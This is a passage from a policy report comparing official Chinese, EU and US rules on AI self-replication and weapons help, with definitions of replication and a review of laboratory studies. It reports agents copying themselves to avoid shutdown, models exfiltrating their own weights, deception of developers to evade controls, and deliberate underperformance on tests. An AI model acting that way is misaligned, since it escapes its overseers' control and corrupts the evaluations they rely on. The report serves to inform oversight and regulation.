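Two further texts came out of the World AI Conference, and both are less specific than the framework. The 2025 conference published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), a set of 13 proposals that appears on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The tenth proposal, on safety, recommends risk assessments, testing, emergency response, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. Self-replication and CBRN weapons do not come up. Concordia AI pointed out that the plan was issued in the conference's name and not directly by the central government, which had not publicly identified any body to carry it out.

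The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) goes somewhat further. The chair wanted agents to have clear limits on what they may decide and do, and asked the world's leading AI companies to develop frontier models "with prudence". The statement also mentions terrorists misusing AI, but not the weapons they might build with it. One of its aims is to "secure the bottom line of security", but it does not define that bottom line. The phrase "bottom line" (底线, dǐxiàn) is common in Chinese official writing and close in meaning to "red line" (红线, hóngxiàn). A chair's statement does not need every delegation's agreement, so it is weak evidence of what the other governments in Shanghai would accept.

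The texts that name the two dangers are therefore the ones with the least force:

| Text | Force | Self-replication | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical document on generative AI, February 2024 | Guidance | Urges caution | Tells providers to watch for misuse |
| Safety framework, September 2024 | Guidance | Warns | Warns and recommends limits on training data |
| National standard on generative AI, April 2025 | Recommended, but supports registration | Not named | Not named |
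| Action Plan, July 2025 | Diplomatic proposal | Not named | Not named |
| Safety framework, September 2025 | Guidance | Warns | Warns and recommends limits on training data |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Regulators' guidelines | Covered at most indirectly | Not among the reported risks |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Political direction | Not named | Not named |
| Chair's statement, July 2026 | Diplomatic statement | Not named | Only terrorist misuse in general |

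### Do Chinese officials fear a catastrophe?

Chinese diplomats raised the risk of losing control of AI early. In July 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI collected these remarks along with a 2025 Davos speech in which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries over AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. But these speeches don't settle much, because officials can be expected to use diplomatic language when addressing foreigners.

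The framework is better evidence because it is a technical manual that seems to be written mainly for Chinese readers rather than to impress foreigners. Officials released the second version during China's own cybersecurity week instead of waiting a few days for the UN General Assembly, where they presented a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. Sheehan and Singer infer from this, and from the standards that followed the first version, that the framework's main audience is domestic. Jiang reported that the CAC also published a commentary on its website in which Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework is meant to protect.

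The Party also has a selfish motive. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control. Officials could find that alarming even if they didn't care about humanity's distant future.

But control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, according to Sheehan and Singer, who think this is unlikely to change. The 2025 standard supports their account. Even TC260's first framework included a principle to prioritise "the innovative development of AI". In July 2025, an industry alliance revised its members' voluntary commitments to include a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but, as Concordia AI noted, did not define those risks.

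Officials also talk about safety for other purposes. The first framework lists foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a safety risk. In the passage where Xi called for human control, he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", apparently a complaint about American technology controls. The promises he quantified in the speech were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford-hosted discussion among specialists, introduced the conference as a crucial chance for Beijing to offer the world an alternative model of AI development.

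Some of the concern is sincere, but it is about powerful AI in an adversary's hands. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. That fear could lead Beijing to want limits on American companies, but it could equally persuade officials that China needs models just as powerful.

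The frameworks' drafters probably do worry about runaway AI and about terrorists with pathogens, but they have so far not persuaded the officials who write binding rules to forbid either. The passage dropped between 2024 and 2025 suggests that officials give these worries lower priority when they choose what companies must test for. In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. The rhetoric has since shifted, in Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay. The grading standard and the promised AI law will be harder tests of that shift, because their drafters will have to decide what a developer must do with a model that can copy itself or teach a novice to make a weapon.

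## What do official Western texts rule out?

The European Union requires the developer of a model that can copy itself or help a novice make a weapon to assess the danger, reduce it, and withhold the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. This appears to go further than Chinese regulators have gone, but it does not forbid either behaviour outright. California and New York require less, mainly that large developers publish a safety plan and follow it. The US federal government and Britain have signed warnings about both dangers, but neither has a binding AI-specific rule on them.

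### What the EU forbids outright

The EU's AI Act contains red lines. *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act's prohibitions, lists ten practices that no safeguard or assessment can make lawful. A company that engages in one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Eight of the ten bans have applied since February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, describes them in *Prohibited practices* as covering manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance. They limit what people may use AI for.

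The European Commission says the bans also apply to AI agents, so they might cover some of what an agent does in order to copy itself. Suppose an agent tricks an engineer into giving it access to a server and then copies itself there. The trick might fall under the ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*), but only if it distorted the engineer's decision in a way likely to cause someone significant harm. None of the ten bans would cover the copying itself.

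Legislators reopened the AI Act's list of prohibitions in 2026 and again left out self-replication and help with weapons. They added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) records that both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Both target a system for what it produces. Legislators could try to ban systems that produce recipes for nerve agents in the same way, although those recipes would be harder to separate from legitimate chemistry. They may get another chance, since the European Commission has to review the list.

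### The EU Code of Practice

The Act deals with replication and weapons elsewhere, through duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the EU market. *Recital 110* of its preamble, as published on the European Commission's site, lists models "making copies of themselves" or training other models among the systemic risks. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

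The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Independent experts drafted the code.

The Code's first appendix lists the ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" among possible sources of systemic risk. It also says loss of control may emerge from self-replication, deception, power-seeking or the autonomous creation of AI models, among other things. The Code covers weapons and cyberattacks too, so it includes the subjects of all five Beijing red lines. One reason may be that Yoshua Bengio, who signed those red lines, chaired one of the Code's working groups. But the scientists in Beijing wanted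 no system to cross the lines, whereas the Code's signatories promise to assess how dangerous their models are and act on the results.

For each of the four risks, a company defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It tests the model, allows a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may "only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this process repeats until every risk is acceptable.

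This ban is conditional, and the company sets the condition. It must justify its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, but the Code doesn't make the ability to self-replicate unacceptable in itself. A model that could copy itself unaided would immediately cross the Beijing line, while the Code would still let its developer sell it after showing, for example, that the model could not access its own weights.

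On weapons, the Code is closer to the scientists' position. The risk it describes includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people, which is similar to the Beijing statement's ban on substantially increasing someone's ability. It also covers the design, acquisition, release and use of a weapon, much as China's safety framework does. But here too, a company may go ahead once it judges that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

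The rules on security come closest to treating the copying itself as wrong. They use the term "self-exfiltration" for a model accessing its own weights or moving them out of secure storage. Signatories must guard against this as they would against a dishonest employee. If their model is involved in a serious security breach of this kind, they normally have five days after finding out to report it to the AI Office, even if nobody was hurt.

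A company is exempt from the security duties, though not the reporting, if its model is less capable than a model anyone can download. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so a release by DeepSeek or Alibaba could exempt the maker of a weaker European model from those duties. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one they could download, but it makes less sense for a model that escapes, because a rogue copy can do damage whether or not a better model is available.

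### The force behind the Code

The Code is "a voluntary tool", according to its drafters' statement in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company may decline to sign it and meet its duties in another way, and signing isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act. The binding part is the Act's own requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider the provider's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount, according to its page on *Article 101*. These powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

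According to the European Commission's page on *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that fails to comply may face a fine. So although the EU has no general ban on self-replicating models, the Commission could take a particular one off the market.

Still, the penalties suggest that legislators took social scoring more seriously than self-replication. A company would risk a fine of up to 7% of its turnover for selling a social-scoring system and up to 3% for negligently letting a model copy itself out of a data centre.

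### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires transparency more than it prohibits conduct. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing "catastrophic risk". The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

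A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
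- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause doesn't cover information that is already public in substantially similar form, unless the only source is another AI model. It therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook, even if the person asking means harm.

SB 53 does not mention self-replication. A model that copied itself to escape its developer would be evading control, but the law covers this only if deaths or damage on that scale are foreseeable. The reporting rules are narrower still. A developer must report the exfiltration of a model's weights if it "results in death or bodily injury", so it would not have to report a model that copied itself to a rented server and harmed nobody. The one exception resembles the scientists' red line on deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls,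 outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, which the EU could fine €15 million. The California fine also applies to a developer that breaks its own published framework, so the state could enforce a company's promise never to release a self-replicating model. However, the company could later delete the promise if it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

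New York came closer to a prohibition and then retreated. According to the text from the New York State Senate, the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and required them to have protocols for reducing that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

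Hochul had a point, since a developer cannot easily tell in advance which risks a court will find unreasonable. But legislators could have defined the forbidden risk more precisely. Instead they repealed the whole article and wrote a new one around California's definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats that definition almost word for word. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

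New York remains stricter than California in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules. The new text also bans large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which covers such things as the company's addresses and owners. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

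### What ministers said in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains the most explicit language on replication from a group of governments. Ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and gave "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" as one example.

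The ministers' statement came two months after the Beijing meeting and uses similar wording. It covers propensity as well as capability. But the ministers described replication as a possible source of risk and did not say that it must not happen. They treated weapons the same way, recognising a severe risk if a model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons. They left out nuclear and radiological weapons, and help given to states, although they reaffirmed the existing weapons conventions.

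The statement came from 27 countries and the EU. China is not among them, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. The list does include other non-Western countries, such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

At the Seoul summit, ministers planned to identify thresholds at which AI risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", in time for the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said in its headline that the countries would "set red lines on AI risk". The UK government's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024) called the outcome "concrete steps", which overstates a plan to identify thresholds. Under both the EU Code and the American state laws, each developer still defines its own thresholds.

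### Washington and London in late 2026

In October 2023, US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required AI developers to report the results of any tests they had run on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation" and on help with biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

No federal law has replaced it with a rule against either behaviour. Bills to ban superintelligence have not passed, and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 as voluntary. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a White House order that aims to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. If the order succeeds, it could remove the only AI-specific duties on these subjects in American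 law without adding a federal rule.

Britain sounds more worried but has no dedicated AI law either. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office reported that Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The "line in the sand" is a general principle rather than a specific red line, much like Xi's demand for human control four months earlier. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

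Both countries make it a crime for people to develop biological or chemical weapons. A terrorist who used a chatbot to do so would break the law, but those laws were not written to specify which questions a developer's model must refuse.

| Text or government | Self-replication | CBRN weapons | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, list of bans | Not named | Not named | Law, with fines up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
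| EU AI Act duties and Code of Practice | Developers must manage the risk | Developers must manage the risk | Binding duties and a voluntary Code, with fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Not named, but developers must address evasion of control | Developers must address the risk | Law, with fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not named, but developers must address evasion of control | Developers must address the risk | Law from January 2027, with fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
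| Seoul statement | Names the risk | Names chemical and biological weapons | Political declaration |
| US federal government | No AI-specific ban or binding duty | No AI-specific ban or binding duty | Voluntary commitments |
| UK government | No AI-specific ban or binding duty | No AI-specific ban or binding duty | Call for an international principle |

### Does the West have only a duty to assess replication?

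None of these governments forbids a model to copy itself, or a developer to build one that can. In that sense, they have no red line on replication. The EU does require developers to assess the risk, reduce it, and hold back a model if they cannot make the risk acceptable. California requires them to address a model's evasion of control, which may or may not involve copying. The US federal government and the UK place no binding duty on developers to assess the risk.

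There is a reasonable case for the EU's approach. The skills a model needs to copy itself, such as moving files and renting servers, also make AI agents useful to software engineers. A ban on the ability to self-replicate might therefore cover many legitimate products, whereas developers can make copying much harder by controlling what a model can access.

The objection to the Code is that it lets a company with a product to sell decide what risk is acceptable, using tests that a deceptive model might manipulate. To address some of this, the Code requires signatories to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. But a company that searches early and finds nobody qualified may carry on without them, provided that it allows for the extra uncertainty.

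The EU's AI Act also applies to Chinese companies, because it covers providers that place models on the EU market even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If DeepSeek or Alibaba offers a model there that is advanced enough to count as a systemic risk, the company has firmer legal duties concerning self-replication in Europe than it appears to have in China.

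## What counts as autonomous replication?

Published definitions broadly agree that an AI system replicates autonomously when it sets up a working copy of itself without human help. They differ on whether a newly trained successor counts as a copy, whether copying on a person's orders counts as autonomous, and whether the copy must be able to keep itself running.

These differences can reverse the conclusion about whether a model has crossed the red line. In December 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that one model from Alibaba and one from Meta had already crossed it. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered both models and reported that no model had crossed a red line.

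### Six definitions

- The Beijing red line from IDAIS bars any system able to copy or improve itself, or to create a comparable new one, "without explicit human approval and assistance".
- The example on the Global Call's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, requires explicit human authorisation but not assistance.
- TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024) treats replication as one step in a loss-of-control scenario, alongside acquiring outside resources and seeking power.
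- "Autonomous replication and adaptation" is an older Western term from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, applied it to a system that can make money, obtain computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its strategy when one fails.
- The Fudan team's later paper defines self-replication as an AI system autonomously creating a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it can access. This is the wording of Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*.
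- The Shanghai AI Lab looks for a complete, working replica that an AI agent deploys onto other machines or clusters without human supervision.

The UK AI Security Institute has its own set of replication tests, RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) groups RepliBench with the Fudan research as studies in which self-replication means copying a model's weights.

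### What the system has to copy

An AI agent needs both a model's weights and software that passes instructions to the model and carries out its commands. The Shanghai AI Lab therefore requires a replica to include the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in. At Fudan, Pan and colleagues counted a copy only if both the model and the agent program were running on the target device and responded to a tester's greeting. By either standard, a system that has only moved its weights to another disk has not replicated.

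Pan and colleagues at Fudan also insisted that a system copy itself rather than another model. In earlier tests, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked models to install Mistral-7B, a publicly available model, and METR had used another called GPT-J. The Fudan researchers objected that a different model could not replicate further, whereas a true replica might. Companies presumably had good reason not to give a model its own weights, but their tests measured only the skills needed for replication.

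Of the six definitions, only the Beijing one expressly includes a successor that the system has trained. Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, contrasts this with copying a weight file, which takes few resources and produces an exact copy. Training a new model on an existing model's output takes billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and days of computing time, and it passes on only part of the existing model's knowledge. Hintze considers this infeasible for large models at present. The resulting model might also fall short of the "similar or greater abilities" in the Beijing text. But an agent inside an AI company could train a successor on the company's own data and computers, and the successor clause seems best suited to this case.

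Hintze also built tiny language models that can do almost nothing except reproduce. A ban on any AI system that can copy itself might, if read literally, cover these harmless programs too. A workable rule would need to apply only to systems above a minimum level of general ability.

### Where the copy has to be

In Fudan's first paper, Pan and colleagues told each system to replicate itself "on the local device", so a second copy on the same machine counted as replication. The later definition refers to a target device, which in practice was a container (a walled-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer) on the same physical server.

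The Shanghai AI Lab's definition specifies other machines or clusters, but its tests use a looser standard. In the lab's updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted a replication when an agent started at least one extra instance of its service within the same cluster, a group of machines that software manages together. They gave full marks only to an agent that set up a separate deployment in that cluster.

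Location matters because a copy on the same server as the original stops when someone unplugs that server. Pan and colleagues required the copy to be independent, meaning that it must keep working if the original stops. They mostly tested open-weight models for this reason. An agent built on a closed model and any copy of it both rely on the developer's computers, so the developer can stop both by turning off one service.

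If replication means copying the model itself, some of the replications reported in the Shanghai tests do not count. The models tested included Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, whose developers do not release their weights, so agents based on them could copy only the software around the model.

### Whether the copy has to support itself

METR's definition is much more demanding than Fudan's. A system has to earn money, perhaps through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on computing power. Kinniment and colleagues worried about what a system might do if it ran for years as thousands or millions of copies. The copies could buy more computers, improve themselves or train more advanced successors.

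The Fudan systems did not have to pay for anything. The researchers gave them a passkey to the target container, and a copy only had to be running and responsive at the end of the trial; it did not have to last a week. A system could therefore meet Fudan's definition of replication even if it could not pay for the computing it needed to keep running.

METR's version describes the danger better, since a copy that nobody can afford to run is not much of a threat. But it is harder to use as a red line. Kinniment and colleagues called a system capable "to the extent that" it can do all four things, which makes replication a matter of degree. Their version is also awkward to test safely, because earning money and acquiring accounts involve other people. In one METR task the agent had to obtain a student's password, and the testers intercepted its emails and simulated the student's replies. Fudan's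 version can be tested in a sealed laboratory with a yes or no result, and that result comes earlier.

TC260's scenario also includes acquiring outside resources, but as part of a description of where AI might be heading. The committee did not specify how much of the scenario would have to happen before a developer should act.

### Ability, tendency or act

The Beijing wording bans an ability, but six months later in Venice, IDAIS asked developers to demonstrate that their systems "will not cross" the Beijing lines. That phrase could refer to what a system can do or to what it will do. Developers would prefer the second reading because it would let them release a model that can copy itself but reliably doesn't.

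METR tested ability alone. When an agent refused a task, the testers replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the agent continue. The Fudan researchers also tested ability, since they ordered the systems to replicate. Their phrase "no human intervention" means nobody helped the systems after they received the order.

The Shanghai tests came closer to measuring propensity. Liu and colleagues told the agents to keep a service available while an automated process kept shutting down parts of it, and never told them to replicate. The task was still a strong hint, because starting more copies is an obvious way to keep a service running.

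This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two Shanghai institutions. Fudan's claim that models had crossed the red line makes sense if the ability to self-replicate is enough to cross it. The Shanghai AI Lab defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as threat scenarios that could lead to them. By those definitions, a model that copies itself on request in a sealed laboratory has at most crossed a yellow line.

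### Four cases

The table applies each definition to four situations. METR and TC260 did not write prohibitions, so their rows show whether each situation fits the danger they describe.

| Definition | An agent starts helper copies on the same server | An open-weight model copies its files to a second machine on a user's order | A closed model moves its weights out of its company unprompted | A model trains a comparable successor under a manager's blanket approval |
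|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Breach if helpers count as copies and nobody assisted | Breach if nobody assisted, despite the order | Breach | Breach if nobody assisted |
| *Appel mondial*, example | Unclear, depends on what the user authorised | No breach if the model cannot copy itself without the order | Breach | Unclear whether blanket approval is explicit |
| TC260 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits in part | Does not fit |
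| Kinniment and colleagues | Does not fit | Fits in part | Does not fit without the other abilities | Fits in part at most |
| Pan and colleagues | Counts if each helper runs its own model | Counts once the copy is running | Counts once the copy is running | Does not count |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Does not count by the definition, but the tests count similar behaviour | Counts once the copy is running, if nobody supervised | Counts once the copy is running | Does not count |

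AI agents already commonly start copies of themselves as helpers. Some of METR's own test agents in 2023 could delegate work to subagents. *From Text to Life* (2024), a paper on artificial life, describes agents that start "siblings" to divide up a task as an early form of self-replication. That definition is reasonable in biology, but a red line based on it would ban a lot of useful software. The number of copies may be a better guide. Liu and colleagues separately recorded how often an agent tried to expand beyond three instances, which helps to distinguish ordinary scaling from a system that keeps multiplying.

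Most people who hear "self-replication" probably imagine a closed model escaping, but not every definition clearly counts that as a breach. Fudan and the Shanghai AI Lab would count it only once the stolen copy was running. METR's researchers did not treat theft of the weights as necessary, nor would it be sufficient under their definition. The EU's Code of Practice avoids the problem by treating "self-exfiltration" as a separate security breach. A red line could likewise prohibit a model from moving its weights without permission, whether or not the copy ever runs.

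The definitions differ most on whether training a successor counts as replication. Definitions based on copying weights exclude it, and RepliBench presumably does too, if Hintze's description is right. But a successor may be more dangerous than a copy, because it could be more capable and nobody has yet tested it.

### Why "approval and assistance" is hard to apply

Adding "without approval" to a ban on the ability to self-replicate changes little, because a model that can copy itself when a user tells it to can normally also do so when nobody has told it to. The exception is a model behind a technical lock, such as a permission system to which only a person has the key. Whether the system can copy itself without approval then depends on how good the lock is. This would give regulators something definite to check, but they would have to test the whole deployment and not just the model.

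The Beijing statement requires human approval for copying but does not specify whose. The developer, the user and the owner of the machine that receives the copy could each have a claim to decide. A criminal who downloads a model and orders it to spread across other people's computers has explicitly approved the copying, which satisfies the rule as written, though nobody would want it to.

Russell's group at the World Economic Forum would forbid an AI system to replicate itself even if a user ordered it to. But the group's article also calls the forbidden behaviour "unauthorized self-replication", which suggests that somebody could authorise it.

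Blanket approval raises the question of how specific a person has to be. Tsinghua CISS points to two tests in international law for whether a state controls an armed group. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the actions in question. "Overall control" requires only that the state funds, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The centre suggests that both tests could apply to AI by analogy, though it does not discuss replication. If a manager tells a model to "do whatever research is needed" and the model trains a successor, the manager would not have effective control but might have overall control.

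The word "explicit" in the Beijing wording suggests the stricter test. China's second safety framework is less demanding because, as Sheehan and Singer noted, it calls for human decisions at "critical stages". That would surely include starting to train a successor, but not starting a tenth copy of a customer service agent.

"Assistance" is even harder to define. Hintze points out that nothing replicates entirely on its own. A virus needs a host, and a computer program needs a machine that somebody built. The Fudan researchers gave their systems a passkey, command-line tools and scripts for starting the model, but withheld the full instructions and deliberately left some necessary software off a list. Counting the passkey and scripts as assistance would mean that the systems did not cross the Beijing line and that hardly any system ever would, but if they don't count, it is hard to say what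 does.

The word "assistance" is still worth keeping because, if a person has to carry out an essential step for every copy, the number of copies cannot grow faster than people can act. Approval alone does not limit growth this way, because one carelessly worded approval could authorise a million copies. The drafters could have set this limit more clearly by requiring a person to start each new copy. But companies could then no longer let software add and remove copies of an AI service as demand changes, unless the rule exempted copies inside a system that they control.

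### Why open weights weaken a ban on theft

A closed model has to get hold of its own weights before it can replicate independently. Its developer can guard the weights, watch for large transfers and treat any attempt to move them as a security breach. A red line against a model stealing its weights therefore gives developers of closed models a fairly clear duty.

An agent doesn't need to steal an open-weight model to run a copy on another machine. It can download the weights from a public site, as any user can, and the developer has no reason to notice. Kinniment and colleagues at METR left theft out of their definition so that it would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen a model's weights. Releasing the weights deliberately has the same effect as a leak.

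The remaining obstacles are getting access to computers and money, and avoiding detection. Hintze thinks current models are so large that secret copying would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Size is already less of a safeguard for smaller models, such as one of Fudan's successful systems, which has about 14 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer.

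The choice of definition therefore affects Chinese and American developers differently. A ban on stealing weights would mainly constrain OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and would have little effect on DeepSeek or Alibaba when they publish theirs. A ban on the ability to set up a running copy would constrain open-weight developers more, because they cannot rely on guarding the weights and cannot add safeguards to copies already released. It would also affect some American companies, since Meta, Google and Microsoft have all released open-weight models. Negotiators on either side could sincerely oppose runaway AI and still favour the definition that restricts their own companies less.

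### The narrowest common wording

A rule covering only what all six definitions count as autonomous replication has to combine their conditions. It would read roughly: no AI system may, without authorisation from the people responsible for it, obtain computing power outside their control and set up a complete, running copy of itself there that can keep itself going.

The rule's condition on authorisation comes from the Beijing statement and the Global Call, and its condition that the copy be complete and running comes from Fudan and the Shanghai AI Lab. The condition on outside resources comes from TC260 and METR, and the one on the ability to keep going comes from METR. TC260 and METR described a danger but did not propose to forbid it, so treating them as supporters of a ban takes some inference. The rule prohibits the act rather than the ability, since a system that does all this plainly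 has the ability as well.

This wording permits helper copies, copying on the orders of a responsible person, and successors. It also takes effect only once a copy is already running on computers that the developer does not control. Regulators who adopted it would need a yellow line well before that point, for instance when a model first sets up a working copy of itself in a sealed laboratory.

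## Can AI systems already replicate themselves?

Some AI systems can set up running copies of themselves when people tell them to and provide somewhere to run the copies. Researchers have shown this repeatedly since December 2024, with both Chinese and Western models. They have not shown a model getting past serious defences, copying its own weights and then paying to keep the copy running. There is less evidence that models copy themselves without being told to, and most of it comes from tests in which making extra copies was a sensible way to complete the assigned task.

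### The Fudan studies

In their first study, Pan and colleagues tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Each agent started in a folder that held its own weights and code, and the researchers told it to replicate itself there. In ten trials each, the Qwen agent succeeded nine times and the Llama agent five times, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, a Llama agent started a dummy server and treated it as its own model. In another, an agent shut down the program that was running its model.

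OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of replication risk for stronger models, o1 and Gemini 1.0. Pan and colleagues thought the companies' tests had failed to draw out what the models could do. Their own agent software differed mainly by making the model plan more, for example by setting out its next three steps before each action. If such a modest change matters this much, a low score with one team's software is weak evidence of what a model could do with another's. But the tasks also differed. OpenAI's included a Bitcoin wallet and Google DeepMind's included a commercial cloud service, while the first Fudan agents only had to copy themselves on the machine they were already on.

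The second study, from March 2025, tested 32 models with 1.7 to 123 billion parameters, again in ten trials each. This time an agent had to copy itself into a separate container within two hours, or 40 minutes for the smaller models. Pan and colleagues found that eleven models succeeded at least once. A Mistral model from France and a Qwen model from China had the highest success rate, each succeeding in 70% of trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 30%.

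General ability seems to have mattered more than a model's country of origin. Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, tended to succeed more often (the correlation was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match), and no model with an average score below about 39 succeeded. This is a problem for the Beijing red line, because if the ability to self-replicate comes with general ability, banning it may amount to banning capable models.

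### Why critics said this was not escape

The Fudan agents did not escape, because nobody was trying to contain them. The researchers ordered the copying, supplied the weights and, in the second study, gave the agents a passkey to the target container. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Lab objected that a high success rate at copying does not by itself mean a high risk, since risk also depends on the system's surroundings and goals. The Fudan agents also fell well short of the "autonomous replication and adaptation" that Kinniment and colleagues at METR had described.

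The claim that the systems could avoid shutdown needs the most care. In the first study, the researchers added code, as a malicious person might, that ordered the agent to replicate whenever someone tried to shut it down. In the second, Pan and colleagues also described agents that received no order to replicate. While doing an unrelated task, these agents found signs that people intended to shut them down, and copied themselves first. This is much closer to what people fear, but a few successful cases in a staged scenario don't show how often it would happen elsewhere.

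Still, the agents did more than copy files. They had to work out which software was missing, install it, and start both the model and the agent program. One Qwen agent took 32 steps to do this. The critics are right that Fudan did not demonstrate an escape, but a system can cross the Beijing red line without escaping, because the line bans the ability to copy.

### What the British tests measured

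RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, breaks replication into separate skills, including obtaining a model's weights, getting computing power, installing a copy on it and keeping that copy running. In one task, a model has to pass financial services' identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

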